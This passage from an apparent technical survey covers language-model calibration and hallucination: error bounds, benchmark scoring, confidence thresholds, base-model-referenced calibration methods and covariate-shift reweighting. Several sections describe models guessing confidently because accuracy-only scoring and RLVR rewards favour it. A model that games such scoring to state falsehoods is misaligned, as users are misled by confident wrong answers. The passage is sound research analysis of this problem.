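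Take a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p gives errors no probability. The model p̂ has an error rate err = p̂(E), the chance that a text sampled from it is an error. To test the classifier, draw half of the examples from p and the other half uniformly from E. The classifier accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the fraction it gets wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

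err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, is the miscalibration. It equals |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the classifier accepts, p̂(A) is the probability of that set under the model, and p(A) is its probability under the training text.

The proof treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts separately:

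- When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it only 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- Let B be the set of rejected texts. The valid ones among them have probability p(B) in the training text, so they add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can fall on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest falls on errors.

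Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

Log loss keeps δ small for much the same reason as in the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues. δ is the size of the loss's slope as one scales the model's probability for every text in A, so unless δ is zero, some small adjustment would lower the loss. This is a weak form of calibration because it compares the model with the training text on only one set. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has δ = 0, even though it has no information about which of those texts are more likely.

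### Birthdays in numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the classification error with a quantity one can count. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, and the 2 counts its valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know".

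Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and the singleton rate is 20%. The bound is then 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. A model with δ = 0 must give a false date in at least 18% of its responses. With a million examples, the bound falls below 8%, so it is informative only for large training sets.

A simple model comes close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday in its training data, outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer occurs in the text, and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. If birthdays missing from its training data would make up 20% of the answers in the text, it is wrong 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time. Its probabilities are still right, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is correct one time in 365. The falsehoods come from sampling, which produces a sentence that asserts one date without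 its probability.

Examples of "I don't know" in the training text do not solve the problem, because they reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's. Someone who writes an obituary knows the person's birthday, for example, even when the model does not. Real training text also contains errors, which the theorem leaves out, so actual error rates may be higher.

### How a model that abstains escapes the bound

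Suppose fine-tuning teaches the same model to say "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen, so its error rate falls to zero. The classifier now accepts everything the model says, which means p̂(A) = 1, but the training text still gives 20% of its probability to dates the model never produces. This makes δ = 0.20 and puts the lower bound below zero.

The model is no longer calibrated to the text. But if it is certain of the dates it does give, it is perfectly calibrated about those answers, because they are all correct. The word "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title therefore applies only to calibration to the text, and they say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues likewise describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models.

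Both papers reprint OpenAI's GPT-4 plots to illustrate this trade-off. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration on multiple-choice letters is a different kind of calibration. A model could learn to abstain on unknown birthdays without changing the probabilities it assigns to answer letters. GPT-4 therefore didn't have to lose calibration on multiple-choice questions to produce fewer falsehoods.

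*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model, whatever its calibration. The proof lists all the models and all the inputs, then defines the correct answer to the i-th input as something other than the i-th model's output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* counters that models can abstain when uncertain. This seems right, because the proof counts every output except the defined answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model that leaves some questions unanswered need not say anything false.

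### Why fine-tuned models still guess

If models can abstain, the falsehoods that remain after fine-tuning need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being correct then has an expected score of c, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever c is above zero, even for a guessed birthday, where c = 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

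*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. So o4-mini was more accurate, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

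The comparison shows that accuracy can rank a model that guesses above a more reliable one. It does not show that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. The argument is more direct for RLVR, where the usual reward uses the same scoring rule.

### A stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. The prompt names a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

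c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c > t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) An answer with a 75% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. At 80% the expected score is +0.2, at 70% it is −0.2, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost 3 points.

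The c in this formula is the probability that the policy's own answer is correct, so the standard is no longer the training text. Take the model that is right on 90% of geography questions and 60% of law questions, and suppose it can tell only which subject a question belongs to. With t = 0.75, it should answer the geography questions, gaining an average of 0.6 points each, and decline the law questions, on which it would lose an average of 0.6. If fine-tuning raises its accuracy on law to 75%, answering and declining become equally good, and above 75% it should answer, even though the questions and the original training text are unchanged.

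Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. At every stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being correct is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. The model need not state a probability, and auditors can check its calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The check still depends on the mix of questions. On the exam that is two thirds geography, a model that answers everything is right 80% of the time, which is above the threshold of 0.75, even though it should have declined every law question. Its average score is 0.2, compared with 0.4 if it had declined them. Auditors should therefore check the score as well as accuracy on the questions answered.

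### Tests of threshold grading in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated scoring rules would favour a simple method of reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. They ran four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The table shows each model's result without and with the method.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
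|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the stated penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The models also responded to the stated penalty without the method. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, and would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty if the prompt had not mentioned it. But the models still abstained too little without the method. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

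Prompting alone may not produce behavioural calibration, but training can bring a model closer to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed attempt by Wu and colleagues, who trained a model with randomly chosen thresholds in its prompts and found that it ignored the thresholds.

He and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards. If some responses are correct and the rest are wrong, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The researchers removed the division and scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the largest penalties could otherwise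 destabilise it.

As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have been at least 90% accurate at the 0.9 threshold.

The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA Verified, where the 30-billion-parameter version was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.368, compared with 0.372 for the same base model after ordinary RLVR. Its average score rose from −0.309 to −0.132, which means it declined many more questions but was hardly more accurate on those it answered. The model was trained on mathematics questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Learning when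 to abstain on those evidently did little to help it recognise which of SimpleQA's facts it knew.

Stated thresholds also don't cover most ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and note that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for answers that can hedge or omit details. A model that abstains properly when a prompt includes the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when it doesn't.

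## The base model as the standard for its fine-tuned successor

Correcting a fine-tuned model's confidence usually takes graded answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Several research groups have tried using the base model instead. If pretraining left it calibrated, a developer could treat its confidence as correct and adjust the fine-tuned model to match, using only ungraded questions. But the base model's confidence applies to the answers it would have chosen itself, and fine-tuning changes many of those answers.

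### Better calibrated but less accurate

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. In the chat format, the tuned models were 4.8 points more accurate on average, but their ECE was 15.8 points higher. (This ECE counts the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one.) For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% and ECE from 0.06 to 0.42.

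A base model is sometimes worse calibrated than its fine-tuned successor. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight such pairs on sorting messages by what the user wants. Fine-tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, though the study's measure of confidence was approximate. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that fine-tuning harmed many measures but might improve some on questions without answer options. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become underconfident on mathematics when they reason before answering. A base model is therefore a plausible reference only for tasks on which someone has checked its calibration.

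Even a perfectly calibrated base model would be a misleading standard for a more accurate successor. The base model's average confidence would equal its own accuracy, so a successor with the same average confidence would be underconfident by the difference between the two models' accuracies. That would be about nine points for the small Gemma model and less than two for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

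### Fitting a temperature to the base model

The method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* introduces, starts from a simpler procedure. For each ungraded multiple-choice question, let p_i be the base model's probability for option i. Let q_i(T) be the fine-tuned model's probability for the same option after dividing its logits by a temperature T. The simple procedure picks the T that minimises the average of

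KL(p ‖ q(T)) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i(T)).

On a question with four options, a fine-tuned model might give B a probability of 0.9 and split the rest equally. B's logit is then log 27, or about 3.3, above the others, and at temperature T the model's confidence in B is 27^(1/T) / (27^(1/T) + 3). Its base model might give B 0.75 and split the rest equally, or it might prefer A, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.15 each for C and D.

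| Temperature | Fine-tuned model's confidence in B | KL if the base model prefers B | KL if it prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

A temperature of 1.5 reproduces the base model's probabilities exactly when the models agree. When they disagree, the divergence keeps falling as the temperature rises, because the base model gives B, the fine-tuned model's top option, a probability of only 0.2, and no temperature can bring that option below 0.25. The best fit therefore makes all four options equally likely.

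The DACA researchers state as a proposition that the best temperature for a question is infinite if the base model gives the fine-tuned model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. Their proof assumes that the divergence falls steadily as the temperature rises, which is true in the example because the three losing logits are equal, but not in general. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *SupportCal* that the best temperature is finite if and only if the average of the fine-tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. Suppose the fine-tuned logits were 4 for B, 3 for A and 0 for C and D, and the base model still gave A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.2. The weighted average would be 2.3 and the plain average 1.75, so the best temperature would be finite even though B's base probability is below 1/k, which is 0.25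 here.

Over a whole set of questions, the average of these differences determines whether the best temperature is infinite. In the example, an agreement question contributes +1.65 and a disagreement question −0.16, so the best temperature would be infinite only if there were about ten disagreements for every agreement. The usual harm is a temperature that is finite but too high. If the models agree on 700 of 1,000 such questions and disagree on 300, the base model gives the fine-tuned model's choices an average probability of 0.585. The procedure reproduces that average with a temperature of about 2.3.

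DACA corrects for this by leaving out every question on which the two models choose different options. In the example, the temperature returns to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.75. The developer then applies that temperature to all questions, including those on which the models disagree.

### How well agreement questions work

The researchers compared DACA with ordinary temperature scaling on graded answers. On MMLU they fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

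| Fine-tuned model | Test set | Uncorrected | DACA | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MedMCQA | 26.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Matching the labelled method on MMLU is limited evidence, because that method had few graded questions per subject to fit on. The MedMCQA results are stronger evidence, because there the labelled method was fitted on 30% of a large dataset. Some of the remaining error on MMLU probably comes from the small test sets, since ECE computed from a few answers per bin is above zero even for a calibrated model.

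DACA also worked after different stages of fine-tuning. For versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, it lowered ECE from 14.9 to 4.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, from 25.1 to 5.4 after DPO, and from 25.2 to 6.0 after RLVR. To apply it to open-ended questions, the researchers had each model judge whether a proposed answer was correct, which turns the task into a yes-or-no choice. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 31.0 to 5.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only from 47.2 to 25.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

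### Restoring the disagreement questions

Leaving out disagreements discards much of the data. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuned models and their own base models chose different options at median rates of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When they put randomly chosen disagreement questions back at full weight, ECE fell until roughly 40–60% of them were included, then rose.

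The 1,000-question example suggests why. Suppose that the models are right on 80% of the questions where they agree, and that on the 300 disputed questions the fine-tuned model is right on 135 and the base model on 115. The base model is then calibrated overall, with an average confidence and an accuracy of 67.5%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is 69.5%. Setting its temperature using all the questions gives it an average confidence of 58.5%, eleven points too low. Using only the agreements gives it 75%, 5.5 points too high, so the right temperature lies between the two.

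The base model's probabilities were too low for both groups of questions. It gave the shared answers a probability of 0.75, but 80% of them were right, because agreement with a second model is evidence that an answer is right. It gave the fine-tuned model's disputed answers 0.2, but 45% of them were right. A base model can be calibrated over all questions without being calibrated over the subsets where a more accurate model agrees or disagrees with it. DACA assumes that the base model's probabilities are a good guide to correctness wherever the two models agree, which is only approximately true.

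SupportCal keeps agreement questions at full weight and gives each disagreement question a weight between 0 and 1, the product of two numbers:

- The base model's probability for the fine-tuned model's choice, divided by its probability for its own favourite. In the example this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
- The average of the same ratio across a few other base models of similar size. The method selects the combination of models that, on average, gives the most support to the fine-tuned model's disputed choices.

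If the second number is 0.6, each disputed question has a weight of 0.24. The fitted temperature in the example is then about 1.7 and the confidence is about 70%, close to the true accuracy. This is only an illustration, since the method doesn't guarantee that the weights will balance the two errors.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, SupportCal with two additional base models lowered ECE for all 12 models on MedMCQA, from an average of 6.65 points with DACA to 5.07. With one additional model, it lowered ECE for all seven models on MathQA, from an average of 7.79 to 5.70. The gains varied widely. ECE fell from 9.2 to 2.9 for the smallest Gemma model on MedMCQA, but only from 7.5 to 7.4 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MathQA. The other base models affect the result. With only the first of the two ratios as the weight, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 8.4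 on MathQA, worse than DACA's 6.1.

Luo and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with labelled temperature scaling. They did include CAPE, which averages a model's predictions over different orderings of the options and uses no base model. Its average ECE was slightly better than DACA's on MathQA, at 7.53, but far worse on MedMCQA, at 17.96. Some of the overconfidence on MathQA may therefore come from sensitivity to the order of the options, which a developer can reduce without using the base model.

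A temperature also gives the same confidence to questions with the same logits, whatever weights are chosen. In the example, the fine-tuned model's confidence is about 70% both on shared answers, which are right 80% of the time, and on disputed answers, which are right 45% of the time. The errors cancel only for this mixture of the two groups. Reporting a separate confidence for each group would correct this, but someone would need graded answers to set the two figures.

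### Scoring the fine-tuned model's own answer

Comparing probabilities over a fixed list of options does not work for free-form answers, because two models rarely write the same text. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the fine-tuned model's answer through the base model. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens, each given the question and the preceding tokens. This avoids one fault of the simple procedure, because the base model scores the answer that the user will see.

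However, the average token probability cannot be read directly as a probability of being correct. If the base model gives the first token of a surname a probability of 0.2 and the second, given the first, a probability of 1.0, the average is 0.6, but the model would write that name only 20% of the time. The theory that explains why base models tend to be calibrated concerns the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. It does not imply that this average will match accuracy, so that has to be tested empirically.

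Tan and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models. The table gives ECE in the order uncorrected / BaseCal / labelled temperature scaling.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.031 / 0.023 | 0.453 / 0.246 / 0.046 | 0.526 / 0.296 / 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.112 / 0.090 | 0.556 / 0.316 / 0.130 | 0.601 / 0.322 / 0.097 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.027 / 0.029 | 0.440 / 0.230 / 0.074 | 0.446 / 0.213 / 0.059 |

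BaseCal nearly matches the labelled method on TriviaQA, and it has a lower ECE than DACA on MMLU for all three models. On SQuAD and on Natural Questions, whose questions come from search-engine users, it removes only about half of the calibration error and leaves two to five times as much as the labelled method. SQuAD's questions were written about particular passages, but the prompt in this experiment contained only the question. A base model can continue such a question with a plausible name or date, and a high token probability may reflect that plausibility more than knowledge of the answer.

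Running a second model on every answer is slow, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the fine-tuned model's final internal activations to the base model's. Training the map requires questions but no graded answers, and the resulting confidence is nearly as good, with an average ECE of 0.186 across all their tests, compared with 0.164 when the base model is run. For Llama, the map's ECE hardly changed when the training questions came from a different dataset, while the ECE of labelled temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average. The map was still less well calibrated than the labelled method for Llama on the four free-form datasets. Its average ECE there was about 0.20 even with matching training questions. The labelled method's was 0.06 with matching questions, and the reported rise implies at most about 0.18 without them.

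### Models that reason before they answer

Tan and colleagues did not test complex reasoning, where the fine-tuned model's text may be very different from anything the base model would write. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested it in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, using five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, two in mathematics and three in general or scientific knowledge. Each reasoning model answered each question once, and its base model scored that answer twice, once without the chain of reasoning and once with the whole response. For comparison, the researchers sampled 100 more responses from the reasoning model and measured self-consistency, the share that gave the same answer.

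The table gives calibration error / AUROC, averaged over the five models. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

| Dataset | Base model, answer only | Base model, whole response | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.807 / 0.490 | 0.401 / 0.385 | 0.037 / 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.675 / 0.544 | 0.362 / 0.353 | 0.064 / 0.903 |
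| SciQ | 0.608 / 0.397 | 0.245 / 0.418 | 0.168 / 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.479 / 0.504 | 0.245 / 0.357 | 0.123 / 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.346 / 0.480 | 0.136 / 0.429 | 0.204 / 0.718 |

The reasoning models answered about 91% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so an error of 0.807 must mean that the base models, which did not see the reasoning, gave very low probabilities to correct answers. Including the reasoning reduced the error but made the ranking worse on every dataset except SciQ. When the base models scored whole responses, the AUROC was below 0.5 on all five datasets, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling could not fix this, nor could any other calibration map that preserves the order of the scores.

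Whole responses had a lower calibration error than self-consistency on WebQuestions, but their AUROC there was 0.429, so the lower error would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. The TriviaQA result is the most informative, because BaseCal did so well on that dataset with models that answered briefly. The two studies used different models, prompts and error measures, but the contrast suggests that a base model's scores can be useful for short answers and useless for answers reached through long reasoning. Zollo and colleagues attribute the failure to the long chains of thought and to abilities that the base model lacks.

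Self-consistency had one advantage in this comparison, because it used 100 extra responses per question. Zollo and colleagues' own method draws only two responses to each ungraded question and records whether they agree. One pair gives a noisy estimate for a single question, but the expected value of that estimate is exactly the self-consistency. The method can therefore pool many questions to fit a calibration map from token probabilities to the rate of agreement. Once fitted, the map needs only one response per question. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, it cut ordinary ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a map trained on graded answers.

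Agreement is not correctness either. If Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, S is the answer's self-consistency and C is the reported confidence, then at each level of C

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

Ungraded questions can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between how often the model repeats an answer and how often that answer is right, which is large when the model makes the same mistake every time. Unlike the base model's confidence, however, this standard refers to the policy that is writing the answers.

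DACA's performance after reinforcement learning depends heavily on the questions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, applied it to models trained to search for information in several steps. On Natural Questions, it ranked answers about as well after that training as before, with an AUROC of 0.66 both times. But its ECE on the trained models was 0.027 on TriviaQA, 0.110 on PopQA, 0.155 on HotpotQA and 0.310 on MuSiQue. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.223 to 0.244, while reporting 50% for every answer would score 0.25. The low ECE on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that the method recovered much information about individual answers.

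The base model's confidence may still indicate where fine-tuning will change the policy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models wrote solutions to 60 competition math problems, and the researchers looked for the 10% of token positions where a model trained with reinforcement learning differed most from its base model. The base model's uncertainty distinguished these positions from the rest with an AUROC of up to 0.98. But no strategy they tried using only the base model could supply the right token at those positions.

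### A standard or an estimate

All the studies of these methods judge them by how often the fine-tuned model's answers are correct. If the base model's confidence were the standard, the natural choice would be the simple procedure, which minimises the distance from the base model over every question. The DACA paper rejects this procedure because it makes the fine-tuned model underconfident, which is a fault only if the standard is that model's own accuracy.

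Their experiment with GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. Its base model is not public, so they used three small base models from other companies. These reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 points to between 7.0 and 8.0. The best-calibrated reference gave the best result, and the worst-calibrated gave the worst. A reference model can evidently be useful even if the model it corrects was not built from it, as one would expect of an estimate of how hard the questions are.

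If fine-tuning only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the two models would always choose the same answer and be equally accurate, so the base model's confidence would be exactly as correct for its successor as for itself. Median disagreement rates of 28.9% and 46.7% suggest that this seldom happens, although differences between the two models' prompts may account for some of the disagreement.

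These methods need no labels to fit the confidence, but checking it still requires them. With BaseCal, Llama had an ECE of 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on SQuAD, and a developer with only the ungraded questions would have had no direct way to tell the two cases apart. If a developer can grade a few hundred answers, the sample should include many on which the base and fine-tuned models disagree, because the base model's confidence in those cases is about a different answer.

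## Calibration maps carried to new kinds of questions

A developer can also save grading work by fitting a calibration map on questions whose answers are already graded and applying it to a different set of questions. If the policy, its prompt and the grading rule stay the same and only the mix of questions changes, the change is called covariate shift. Under some conditions, a developer can correct for it without grading any new answers.

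### Reweighting the old answers

Let x be a question, and let z be 1 if the policy answers it correctly and 0 if not. Let ℓ be the loss that the developer minimises to fit the map, such as the Brier score. If p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the frequencies of each question in the graded set and in use, the expected loss on the new questions is

E_new[ℓ] = Σ_x p_new(x) · Σ_z P(z | x) · ℓ(x, z)

= Σ_x p_old(x) · w(x) · Σ_z P(z | x) · ℓ(x, z)

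= E_old[w(x) · ℓ], where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The loss on the new questions therefore equals a weighted loss on the old ones. Pampari and Ermon (2020) prove this for calibration losses in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* and use it to refit existing kinds of calibration map. The technique, called importance weighting, requires a sample of the new questions but no grades for them.

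Suppose the developer has graded 300 answers from the mostly-geography exam, and the model was right on 180 of the 200 geography questions and 60 of the 100 law questions. The new exam is two-thirds law. Geography is half as common there and law is twice as common, so each geography answer gets a weight of 1/2 and each law answer gets a weight of 2. The correct answers have a total weight of 180 × 1/2 + 60 × 2 = 210, out of 300 for all answers. A map that gives the same confidence for every question should therefore give 0.7, which is the model's accuracy on the mostly-law exam.

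Pampari and Ermon tried the method on synthetic data for which they knew the true weights. They first fitted a map without weights. Among cases with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive in the old data, but nearly 100% in the new data. A map fitted with the weights came close to one fitted on labelled new data.

The derivation assumes that every kind of question in the new set also occurs in the old set, since otherwise w(x) is infinite, and that P(z | x) is the same in both sets. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. If x is the full text of a question, the policy has the same chance of answering it correctly in either set, but hardly any new question will appear word for word among the old ones. If x is only the subject, the two sets overlap, but the law questions must be equally hard in both. If the graded law questions came from a first-year course and the new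 ones come from practising lawyers, a weight of 2 corrects for the number of law questions but not for their difficulty.

The developer also has to estimate w(x). Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train a classifier on an equal mixture of old and new inputs. If it gives an input a probability g(x) of being old, then w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x). Large weights are very sensitive to errors in g. A weight of 20 corresponds to a g of about 0.048, and an estimate of 0.06 would reduce the weight to about 16. Park and colleagues bound the squared error in the weights by 2(1 + U)⁴ times the classifier's squared error, where U is the largest possible weight. That factor is 162 when U is 2 and about 389,000 when U is 20.

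Both teams try to keep the weights small by learning features in which old and new inputs look alike. This increases the overlap between the two sets of inputs, but it could also discard the differences that make the new questions harder.

Even exact weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

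which is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example, the weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to 450, so the 300 graded answers are worth 200. If only 10 of the 300 had been law questions, each would need a weight of 20 and each geography answer a weight of about 0.34. The effective sample size would then be about 22, and the standard error of the estimated accuracy would be about ten percentage points.

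### Why ungraded questions are not enough

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method works without assumptions of this kind. Even a developer who knows the old labelled distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if some assumption about the shift fixes the probability of each label given the input.

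Their result about accuracy also matters for calibration, because a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Anyone can compute average confidence without grades, so a method that guaranteed calibration on ungraded questions would also give the model's accuracy on them.

Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same ungraded data are consistent with two different error rates. A similar case is easy to construct for a language model. Suppose that 50 of 100 graded answers are correct, and that 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones are short. Then 80% of short answers and 20% of long answers are correct, and a calibration map reports 0.8 and 0.2. On the new questions, 62% of the answers are short. There are at least two explanations:

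- The model receives more of the questions that it answers briefly, and short and long answers are as reliable as before. Its accuracy is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57%, and the map is still calibrated.
- The questions are easier, and correct and incorrect answers have the same typical lengths as before. Its accuracy must then be 70%, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The map is about 13 points underconfident.

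The first case is covariate shift and the second is label shift. The ungraded answers look the same in both, so no analysis of them can show which map is right.

Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating a model's accuracy on new examples. It sets a confidence threshold so that the fraction of old examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The fraction of new examples above the same threshold is the estimate. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. Garg and colleagues' theorem implies that the method must fail under some other shifts.

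Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers instead of a probability, has the same limitation. For multiple-choice questions, a developer takes the probabilities that the model gave to the correct options in a graded set and finds the level that 90% of them reach. For each new question, the system outputs every option whose probability reaches that level. If the graded and new questions come from the same distribution, the output will contain the correct option at least 90% of the time. This guarantee, called coverage, differs from calibration because it applies to one chosen rate, averaged over all questions, and doesn't give the probability that any particular option is correct. A poor model can achieve it by outputting large sets.

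Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction uses w(x) to compute the level. Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that some assumption of this kind is necessary here too. Without one, a method that guarantees 90% coverage from ungraded new inputs must, in the worst case, output at least 3.6 of the four options on average.

Doula's own method relies on pairs of unlabelled inputs that share the same correct label, such as a radar image and an optical image of the same place. It learns to convert one kind of input into the other, so that the old labels apply to the converted inputs, and then corrects for imperfect conversion. On one image benchmark, the effective sample size rose from 13% to 92% of the unlabelled sample as the conversion improved. In 11 of 328 image settings, coverage without the correction fell more than a percentage point below the target. A cautious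 correction restored coverage in all 11 but made the prediction sets 1.8 times as large on average.

### Early tests on language models

Studies of image classifiers, including Ovadia et al. (2019), had found that calibration on one distribution often does not carry over to another. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) ran an early test of this on a language model's stated confidence. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task, and fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers it had already given. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The target confidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on questions of the same type and size, so an easy sum could get a low target if most sums like it were hard.

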